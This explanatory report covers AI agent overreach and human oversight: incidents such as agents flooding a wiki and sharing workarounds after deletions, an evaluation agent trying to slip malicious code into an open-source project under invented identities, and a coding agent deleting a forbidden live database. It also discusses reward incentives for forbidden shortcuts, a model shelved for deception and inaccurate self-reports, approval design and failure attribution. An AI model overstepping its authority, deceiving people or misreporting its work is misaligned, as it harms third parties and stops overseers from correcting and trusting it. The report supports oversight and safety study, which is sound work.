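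Investigators cannot examine an incident they don't know about. In September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. Fortune (2026) reported that after the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

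### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found overreach in its own evaluations in July 2026. It had told agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI (2026), in its account of third-party evaluations, adds that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. They didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

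AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

The overall figure is about 8% of runs, but the rate differed greatly among the seven models AISI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two of the actions in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in what must have been nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

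Even these rates are hard to interpret, because the runs influenced each other. One agent publicly posted instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left where others could find it. If one agent's discovery led to several later actions, ten affected runs are weaker evidence than ten independent runs.

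As the designer of the test, AISI took responsibility for the incident. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the first security alert, contacted the people and companies affected, and admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is introducing tighter network controls and monitoring during runs, and plans an outside review by METR. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope and safeguards of tests with outside partners.

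### A deleted business database

Overreach can also happen in everyday commercial work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He wrote on social media that he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, and that it had then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

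Lemkin had forbidden the deletion, but the agent's permissions allowed it, just as the payment tool allowed the two payments of £75. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Replit thus accepted responsibility for leaving the permission open, although it had not told the agent to delete anything.

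### Why agents overreach

Some overreach may occur because nobody stated a limit. AISI lists a lack of instructions about the internet and social engineering (manipulating people to get round security) among the contributing causes. It had previously been unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such instructions. A missing limit explains other cases less well. Lemkin had stated his limit, the Medicare portal had refused access, and many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had produced text saying that the attack was out of scope.

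An agent can also be wrong about where it is. Irregular, a security testing company, instructed OpenAI's models to attack a simulated target and told them they had no internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. A stricter instruction to stay in the simulation might not have helped, because the instructions gave the model false information about its surroundings.

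Obstacles explain more of the Hugging Face case. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally made impossible.

AISI saw a similar pattern in some of its runs, where an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had everything they needed, so AISI doesn't regard impossible tasks as a full explanation. An impossible task also doesn't explain why the agent kept going when it could have stopped and reported the problem.

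Training may explain the persistence. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader rewards successful attempts, making similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools. These attempts became more common during the run, as did unauthorised messages between agents.

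A simplified calculation shows how training could have this effect. Suppose that passing the grader earns one point and stopping earns s points. A forbidden shortcut passes with probability q, and the grader catches it with probability d and deducts k points. On average, the shortcut earns more than stopping if

q − dk > s.

If stopping earns nothing and the grader never catches cheating, even a shortcut that works once in 1,000 attempts earns more on average than stopping. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when necessary. This raises both the chance of catching cheating (d) and the reward for stopping (s).

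A high reward for stopping also gives an agent reason to abandon difficult but legitimate tasks. If s is 0.2, the agent does better to abandon any task that it has less than a 20% chance of completing. The developer can avoid this by rewarding stopping only on impossible tasks, but that requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and ExploitGym's developers did not always know.

Training is the most plausible explanation for why agents continued after a refusal or after noting that an action was out of scope. Impossible tasks gave them more occasions to do so. The evidence about training is still incomplete. It comes mainly from OpenAI's own analysis, OpenAI says only that reinforcement "may have contributed", and METR's terms excluded the question.

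### How far the incidents apply to ordinary use

Most of these agents were working in unusual conditions.

| Incident | Task | Internet access | Protections missing or reduced | Known fault in the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | Research medical spending | Open | Usual safeguards for public models | None reported |
| Hugging Face | Exploit flaws in assigned software | Meant to be blocked | Production safeguards and monitoring of reasoning | Some tasks were impossible |
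| AISI | Attack simulated networks | Open on purpose | Cyber classifiers | Some instructions suggested there was no permitted solution |
| Irregular | Attack a simulated target | Meant to be blocked | Safeguards reduced for testing | Accidental connection, and a real site with the target's name |

The rates in these tests therefore don't carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks by a factor of more than 100. AISI stresses that the public cannot use the models in the configurations it tested, and that it found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. It is also unsure when the agents reasoned as if the targets were real and when they reasoned as if the targets were part of a fictional exercise.

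The reduction is large, but OpenAI measured it only on its own models and on one kind of task. Even a low rate can produce many cases at scale. If an unprotected agent overreached in one run out of 100 and safeguards made this 100 times rarer, a business with a million runs a year would still have about 100 cases. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other cases that emerged after the Hugging Face attack, including agents that targeted websites of two US government bodies and more than 50 instances of agents posting ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing sites.

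The Medicare breach is probably the most relevant of the four cases to a business. In the other three, OpenAI, AISI and Irregular had told the agents to attack something, and the agents attacked the wrong targets or used the wrong means. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research question and still broke into a computer system. The case shows that a harmless task can lead to overreach, but not how often this would happen with a public product, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards.

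### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about whether the model stayed within its authority. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them did not accurately report what it had done.

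Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it could continue without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles. One reason, shown by the calculation about rewards for stopping, is that the same change in training can make an agent less likely to stop early or to accept a refusal.

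These were tests of a model that OpenAI intended to sell, so they suggest that overreach is not confined to experiments with the safeguards off. But the press accounts give no failure rates, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how strict the standard was. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

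If a shop replaces the model in Version B with a more persistent one, the desk may resolve more of the difficult complaints. Before the change, the manager should have someone test what the new model does when the payment tool refuses a refund. The tester should check the payment records as well as the agent's report, because a model that splits a £150 refund into two payments may not mention it.

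## What human approval during a run can settle

A shop could try to stop its agent from splitting a £150 refund into two payments of £75 by having a clerk approve each payment. This works only if the clerk can see that the agent has already paid £75 on the same order, because the second request looks ordinary on its own.

### Four things a person can approve

A person can approve the agent's goal, its plan, a single action or the finished result.

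| Approval of | What the person sees | What they can still change | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | The task and the agent's permissions | Both, before the run starts | A reckless goal or excessive permissions |
| A plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Any step, before the agent acts | A step that is plainly wrong or missing |
| An action | One request, such as £150 to a particular card | Whether this action happens | An error that the request made visible |
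| A result | What the agent has written or done | A draft, but not a payment already made | Using a bad draft, or ignoring a bad payment |

A manager who approves the goal "clear today's claims according to the policy" has not read any of the claims. Approving a plan settles more than approving a goal, but a plan that includes "refund the customer" may not specify the amount, and the agent may depart from the plan unless software prevents it.

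A clerk who approves actions one at a time sees the exact amount of each but may not see how they are related. For example, nine refunds to the same bank account can each look reasonable. Someone who reviews the day's results could spot the pattern, but by then the money has gone, so they are acting as an auditor.

### When an approval carries authority

Approving a refund gives a clerk authority over it only if the clerk could have recognised and stopped a bad one. This requires relevant information, enough time, the competence to judge the claim and the power to refuse it. The payment made must also be the one the clerk approved.

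The agent's own account of a claim does not give the clerk enough information. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. To catch the fraudster with the broken lamp, the clerk would need to see the eight earlier claims with the same photograph.

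An approver can lack the competence to judge what they are approving. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software for them but lack the engineering knowledge to review it. An approver can also lack the power to refuse, even when the screen has a "refuse" button. If the manager reprimands clerks for holding up the queue, the clerks will learn not to press it.

The last condition fails when something changes between the approval and the payment. The single-use grants that Wu and colleagues proposed would prevent this.

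### Four hundred refunds a day

Suppose Version B handles 400 refunds a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds approving each one. This takes

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 200 minutes,

or three hours and 20 minutes. If the clerk had to approve all 20 steps of every refund, it would take almost 67 hours. Thirty seconds is enough to compare an amount with a limit, but not to investigate a claim. At the six minutes that staff need for a claim the agent refers to them, 400 refunds would take 40 hours a day, which is a full day's work for five people.

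The shop could ask for approval only for refunds above £50. If 40% of refunds are above that amount, as in the earlier example, the clerk reviews 160 a day in 80 minutes. The other 240 go through without review, including any where the agent accepted a false description or paid twice for the same lamp, and a fraudster who discovers the threshold will keep claims below it.

Another option is to review only irreversible actions. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, so a refund desk might have to review all 400 refunds. The shop could make most refunds reversible by holding card payments until the evening. If that left 40 instant bank transfers, the clerk would need only 20 minutes to review them. But the clerk would not review a mistaken card refund of £95, and the delay would help only if someone noticed the mistake before the evening.

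None of these arrangements catches the agent's mistake when it wrongly refuses a refund, because a refusal leaves no payment to approve. The shop would have to sample refusals separately. It could also sample the small refunds. Checking 5% of the 240 would add 12 refunds and six minutes to the review.

Reviewing fewer refunds can even catch more errors if the clerk pays closer attention to each. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, whatever the amount. There will be eight wrong refunds a day on average, and 3.2 of them will be above £50. If a clerk who reviews everything spots a share r₁ of the errors, and a clerk who reviews only the larger refunds spots a share r₂, the smaller review catches more when

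3.2 × r₂ > 8 × r₁.

The ratio r₂/r₁ has to exceed 2.5. The smaller review could still save more money below that, because the errors it catches are larger.

### How many dangerous requests people catch

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable so far. The two are hard to separate because a reviewer who has approved 50 harmless requests is both more tired and more trusting.

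Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. At some point in each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary request. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

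The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. People may be more careful with their own projects, though they may also handle far more requests in a working week. The fall from 17% to 5% is a factor of about 3.4, larger than the factor of 2.5 in the refund example, but a clerk with 160 refunds to review would pass the 50th request well before the end.

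Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Human approval added almost nothing for commands as obviously dangerous as these. A clerk who reviews refunds may add more, because someone who knows the customer can recognize a bad claim that a classifier might pass as ordinary.

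Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the users in the two groups may have been doing different work.

People seem to look harder at some kinds of request than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows that they don't approve everything by habit. Some probably reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

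Many users also turn approval requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

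Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing their method from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubles with experience, but more than 90% of turns still run without interruption. The data can't show whether users were watching during those turns. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that at least some users follow the work closely.

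Watching a run works better for code than for payments, because a programmer can often undo a change. In a sample of almost a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering. If a refund takes 20 steps and one is an immediate payment, 5% of the steps are irreversible, and the payment may go through before anyone can interrupt it.

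### Who may approve an agent's code

Software teams had formal approval steps long before they had agents. A programmer submits a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews and approves it before someone merges it into the main program. Coding agents now submit pull requests too.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines who may take each of these steps. Farrag and Saber archived 121 documents, including the manuals of four coding agents and 18 terms of service and related policies from seven companies. They compared the documents on nine stages of the work, from assigning a task to putting the finished code into use.

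GitHub, a website where developers store and review code, has the clearest separation of roles. Only people with permission to edit a project can assign work to its Copilot agent. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who assigned the task cannot approve it either, so any approval the project requires must come from someone else. A shop could similarly bar the manager who wants every claim cleared by Friday from approving the refunds.

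The four agents differ most at the point of merging.

| Agent | What the documentation says about merging its work |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | A person must review and merge it |
| Devin | The company recommends human review but doesn't require it |
| Cursor | An agent can approve changes up to a risk level that the user has set |
| Claude Code | Auto mode blocks a merge that no person has approved, unless a person overrides the block. Outside auto mode, the company only advises review |

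Even GitHub's rule is less strict than it appears. Farrag and Saber found a separate page describing how a user can tell a Copilot session to merge a pull request as soon as the project's other rules allow it. On 1 September 2026, GitHub also announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer approve changes, though the option is off by default.

Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, but its approval product can do that evaluation for them. A user may set the risk level in January and never see a change that the agent approves in June. The user can fairly be held responsible for the risk level, and for leaving it unchanged after problems appeared, but has not judged that particular change. As Farrag and Saber point out, the user may still be responsible under the contract, because people can delegate a task and remain responsible for it.

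Of the 18 checks that Farrag and Saber classified, 15 block the work until they are completed. But users can switch 13 of those 15 on or off, or may have permission to bypass them. Even a compulsory check may require only "a click, not a demonstrated judgement", because someone can pass it by approving without reading.

With GitHub's automatic merging, the change that goes through can differ from the approved one. A reviewer can approve a pull request that merges later, once its tests pass. Until then, anyone with permission to edit the project, including an agent, can add more code without cancelling the merge. GitHub offers settings that require a new approval in that case, but Farrag and Saber infer that these settings are off by default.

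The study covers companies' documentation rather than programmers' behavior, and it has not yet been peer reviewed. Its method is also known to miss material. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that the documentation didn't mention something, and later readers found five of them wrong. For evidence of practice, they cite Peralta and colleagues, who manually inspected 717 pull requests from agents. Of those that people had merged, 15.4% showed explicit reviewer involvement. The share that people reviewed could be higher, because a person can read code without commenting.

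### Taking the blame for the system

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest person is blamed, although they had little control over the failure. The people who designed the system or decided to use it are then shielded from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

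Suppose a clerk approves a £90 refund to a fraudster, as the 350th refund of the day. The screen showed the amount, the reported fault and the photograph, but not the fraudster's eight earlier claims. When the owner discovers the fraud, the clerk is easier to blame than the manager because the records show the clerk's name beside the payment. Yet the manager chose the software agent, designed the screen and set the pace of work.

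The clerk approved the refund and should answer for it if the screen showed the earlier claims and there was time to look at them. Elish's idea is not an excuse for every reviewer who makes a mistake. The owner has to ask which conditions for a proper approval the clerk had and who was responsible for the missing ones. In this case, the manager was responsible for them.

Farrag and Saber say their findings are consistent with the risk Elish describes. GitHub records the agent as the author of a change and the person who assigned the task as co-author, while the contract holds the user responsible. They add that settings, not skill or attention, limit the person's control. But the "user" in these contracts is usually a company, so the documents can't show whether individual programmers take the blame.

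Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms give a false sense of security and let agencies and their suppliers "shirk accountability" for the harm that algorithms cause (Green, 2022). The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) gives his example of people who oversee decisions to ban Gmail accounts. They have many cases and a tight schedule, and they may not be good at judging such decisions.

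Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification and evidence through a democratic process.

Anthropic's experiment supports the demand for evidence, because a company that assumed its testers would stop dangerous commands would have been wrong roughly six times out of seven. The experiment doesn't test Green's claim that organisations use reviewers to avoid accountability. A private shop has no democratic process, but its owner can still refuse to count clerks as a safeguard until the manager has measured what they catch.

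### Designing a better review

The reply to Elish and Green is that people review badly when organisations give them bad reviewing jobs. Some evidence for this predates coding agents. Farrag and Saber cite research by McIntosh and colleagues on three software projects, which found more defects after release in parts of the program whose changes reviewers had discussed little. This is a correlation, and the neglected parts may have differed in other ways, but it would be surprising if careful review made no difference.

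One improvement is to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by the severity of a possible mistake, whether staff could reverse it and whether human review was realistic:

- For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts once the employee who made the request confirms its proposal. A reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
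- For about 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it.
- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, people do the work themselves.

IMDA's account gives Dayos's savings on software licences but no error rates, so it shows that the arrangement is practical but not that it is safe. On the refund desk, the agent could pay small, routine claims itself, clerks could approve larger ones, and staff could handle suspected fraud without the agent.

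The shop could also improve the clerk's screen by showing the policy limit, earlier payments on the order and any other claims with the same photograph, and by letting the clerk correct the amount as well as accept or refuse it. IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short while making the risk clear, and asking for a written reason before the riskiest actions. It also proposes showing a confidence score, but the airline tests suggest that the agent's own score could mislead the clerk.

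IMDA recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, to find out whether they are paying attention. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. A clerk who rejects 3% of refunds may have caught every mistake of an agent that is wrong 3% of the time, or may have rejected the wrong refunds.

Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, gives a clearer answer. The manager could add 50 invented claims with mistakes to the queue over a month and make sure none of them is paid. If the clerks catch 40, their detection rate is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. The manager should tell the clerks beforehand that the queue will contain test claims. If the result is bad, the manager should change the screen or the workload before blaming anyone.

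Better design can make a clerk's decision on one refund informed and deliberate, but it can't give the clerk authority over the hundreds the shop has decided not to show them. The manager has to answer for those and for the threshold that determines which refunds the clerk sees.

### The EU's rules and Singapore's guidance

The EU and Singapore both expect people to oversee AI systems, but in different ways. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. It mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to disregard a system's output and stop the system. As Farrag and Saber explain, Article 26(2) also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

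These duties cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the classification that covers coding agents, and an ordinary refund desk probably falls outside it too. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

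IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework covers all kinds of agents, including customer service agents, but is not legally binding. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It asks organisations to decide when an agent must wait for human approval, including before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when it behaves unusually. It also asks them to let users require approval for other actions, such as purchases above a certain amount, and advises them to enforce these requirements in software where possible.

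The Act is stronger on the reviewer's position because it legally requires reviewers to have competence and authority. IMDA gives more practical help with the workload, and it recognizes that review can deteriorate and needs regular checks. A company with a high-risk recruitment agent could use IMDA's methods to prepare for Article 14, but it would still have to decide how many applications one person can properly review in a day.

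## Reconstructing what was authorised and what was done

Suppose Version B refunds £150 for a food mixer, £50 more than the policy allows, and the owner notices the payment six weeks later. The owner needs to know who allowed the agent to pay, what was in its context, what it did, and what caused it to pay the claim rather than refer it to staff. With good records, the owner can answer the first three questions, but finding the cause usually takes an experiment.

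### What the record has to contain

For Version A, the shop needs to keep the release, the form and the stored state, because together they always give the same result. The shop needs to keep a longer record for Version B.

| What to keep | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model and of the software around it | Whether the shop had tested the system that paid |
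| The settings, such as temperature, and any random seed | How to repeat the run |
| The full context at each step, with the origin of each piece of text | What could have influenced each action |
| The retrieved documents as they then stood | Whether someone has since edited or deleted a page |
| Every tool call, with the tool's reply or error | What the agent did |
| The grant in force, with its limits and version number | What the agent was permitted to do at that moment |
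| Any human approval, with what the screen showed | Whether the approver could have seen the mistake |

Retrieved documents are easy to lose. If the record contains only a link to a policy page and someone corrects the page the next day, the investigator will read a version that the agent never received.

The origin of each piece of text matters because models treat the same words differently depending on where they appear to come from. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that presented identical false statements either as the model's own earlier reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Models openly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the statements were presented as coming from one of these other sources.

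In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 220 failed runs to measure how much a fuller record helps an AI investigator find the step that caused a failure. With the complete record, the investigator found the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the text the agents had received, and to 17% when the researchers also removed the description of the system and its settings. The researchers collected the records with software that sat between the agents and the model and copied every request and reply. A shop should do the same, because an agent that writes its own record can leave things out.

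Storage is cheap. If the shop makes 50,000 refunds a year, each with 20 steps and an average context of 10,000 tokens per step, the text comes to about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Companies seem to want such records. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports a survey of 370 executives in which 76.1% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, so they have an interest in the result. Their ten interviews produced a more specific request, for a record of the permissions active when the agent made each decision.

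### Tying the permission to the payment

A shop can keep everything listed in the table and still be unable to show which permission covered which payment. Suppose one log contains a grant issued at 9.00 and another contains a payment made at 14.02. An investigator can't tell from the times alone whether the grant covered the payment, because several grants may have been in force, or the agent may have used none of them.

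Signatures don't solve this if they cover the documents separately. In the system that Bucci and colleagues describe, where an attacker attached a different request to a valid permission, each signature was still valid for its own document. Writing G for the grant and R for the request, the system had

Sign(G) and Sign(R),

and nothing in either signature showed that R had been made under G. The designers replaced them with

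Sign(G, R),

a single signature that fails if anyone changes or swaps either document. On the refund desk, G might be "order 4417, up to £90, today only" and R might be "pay £80 to the original card". The payment service should then sign a receipt that covers the grant, the request and the result, because a request doesn't prove that any money moved.

Bucci and colleagues also want one component to decide whether an action is permitted and a separate one to enforce the decision. If a single program does both, an investigator may not be able to tell a payment that passed the check from one that bypassed it. With the £250 television refund, for example, the owner needs to know whether the ceiling was wrong or the tool never applied it.

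The connection is harder to preserve when agents delegate. An agent that handles part of a claim may shut down within seconds, and the only record of who gave it the work is then lost. An article on delegation from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a message to a customer that involved four agents and two communication protocols, with no log of how the task passed between them. Investigators could trace the message "to a system but not to a decision". The article recommends logging which agent started the task, what permissions it passed on, which agents it called and what each of them accessed. It also promotes tokens that carry this history, including a type defined in a draft standard that its author is developing, but says that none of these approaches is in mainstream use yet.

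Even the £90 refund to the fraudster could be correctly signed at every step, because the signatures prove only that a valid grant covered the payment.

### Finding a cause by rerunning the claim

Suppose the record shows that the agent's search for the food mixer returned three policy pages. One contained the 30-day rule, another contained the £100 limit, and the third was left over from a winter promotion, when the limit was £200. Somebody should have deleted the old page, and anyone reading the record will suspect that it led the agent to pay £150, but the agent might have paid that amount anyway.

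Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that one cannot tell by reading a finished run whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. In a benchmark they examined, where attackers try to make agents do unsafe things, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent in replies from services it called. That high share reflected how the benchmark's designers had built the tests, since they had delivered the attack this way in 84.6% of the tasks. It was not evidence that such replies are especially dangerous.

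To find a cause, the investigator has to change one thing and run the agent again. In the food mixer case, the investigator restores the context as it was when the search results arrived, then runs the agent many times with the old page and many times without it. An imitation payment tool records each request without moving real money. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses the same method on agents that search for information. It deletes one of the ten documents from a search, keeps all the earlier steps unchanged, and replays the run from that point. It attributes every later difference to the missing document, which is valid only if the model would otherwise produce exactly the same output. Version B varies between runs by chance, so one rerun with the page and one without would prove little.

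Suppose the agent pays in 40 of 100 reruns with the old page and in 10 of 100 without it. The page raised the chance of payment by 30 percentage points. The owner wants to know something slightly different, which is whether the agent would have refused this refund if the page had been missing. The reruns give a minimum for that probability:

(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75.

To see why, suppose the investigator runs the agent on the same 100 sequences of random draws with and without the page. With the page, 40 sequences lead to a payment. Without it, only ten do. Even if all ten are among the 40, the other 30 payments would not have been made without the page, so at least 75% of the payments depended on it. The figure could be as high as 100%, because the ten may all be sequences in which the agent refers the claim when the page is present. If the page never turns a payment into a referral,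 the figure is exactly 75%.

Version A needs only two reruns. If the dispute is about an entry in the list of fault codes, the investigator runs the claim once with the entry and once without it. If the program pays the claim with the entry and refers it without the entry, the entry was necessary for the payment.

### How far to trust the 75%

With 100 reruns on each side, chance could shift the results noticeably. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-point difference runs from about 19 to 41 points, and the interval for the 75% minimum runs from about 53% to 87%. With 1,000 reruns on each side and the same proportions, the interval for the minimum would narrow to about 69% to 80%. Whether 53% is enough depends on the burden of proof, which varies with who is asking.

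The calculation also assumes a fair comparison. Both sets of reruns must use the same model, settings, tools and stored data as on the day, and the reruns must be independent. Removing the page also shortens the context, which might by itself affect the model. The investigator can check this by replacing the old page with an irrelevant one of the same length, one of the controls that Pakhomov and Nijkamp list.

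Investigators can fail to restore a system's original conditions even when every copy they restore behaves identically. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment at 24 points and gave some of its tools a small chance of failing. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so only the environment could vary. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original.

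An investigator should therefore compare an unaltered rerun with the original run as well as with other reruns. The differences in this experiment never changed the final result, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would affect a language model. If the shop rents the model, the investigator usually cannot repeat the original run exactly and has to compare proportions instead, which is also impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

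### When several steps contributed

An agent's run often goes wrong before the step that carries out the bad action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The payment request only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

Shah's software tests each step by keeping everything before it and rerunning the process many times from that step to the end, with the model choosing the step again each time. Rerunning an early step also reruns all the later ones, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome, since after that point the refund is more or less certain.

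Two steps can also cause a failure together. Suppose Version B overpays only if its search returns the old page and the model also disregards the £100 limit, and that each independently has a 30% chance of happening in a rerun. If the investigator leaves both to chance, the agent overpays 9% of the time. If the investigator forces both to happen, it overpays every time, an increase of 91 percentage points to divide between the two steps.

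Forcing the old page into the results first raises the rate from 9% to 30%, a gain of 21 points. Forcing it in after the model's error raises the rate from 30% to 100%, a gain of 70 points. The average of the two gains, called a Shapley value, is 45.5 points. The same calculation also gives 45.5 points for the model's error. On an artificial process with the same structure, Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points, close to the correct answer.

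Shah has validated the method only on artificial processes like this one, and it does not cover tools with real side effects. It also assigns shares of the cause, not of the blame. A 45.5% share of the cause does not make the employee who left the old page online 45.5% to blame for the refund. The employee may not be to blame at all if the manager never told anyone to remove expired promotions.

### How accurately people and models find the faulty step

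Replaying every step of every disputed refund would take many runs, so investigators often read the record first and look for the step that seems wrong. Several research groups have tested whether language models can find that step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

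Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on part of the same dataset. They found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, but in only 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. The long set is small enough that one run changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. A specialised method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0% overall. In tests by Chen and colleagues, letting the investigating model rerun parts of the task raised accuracy only from 30% to 33%. A refund takes about 20 steps, so a tool like these would probably name the wrong step at least half the time.

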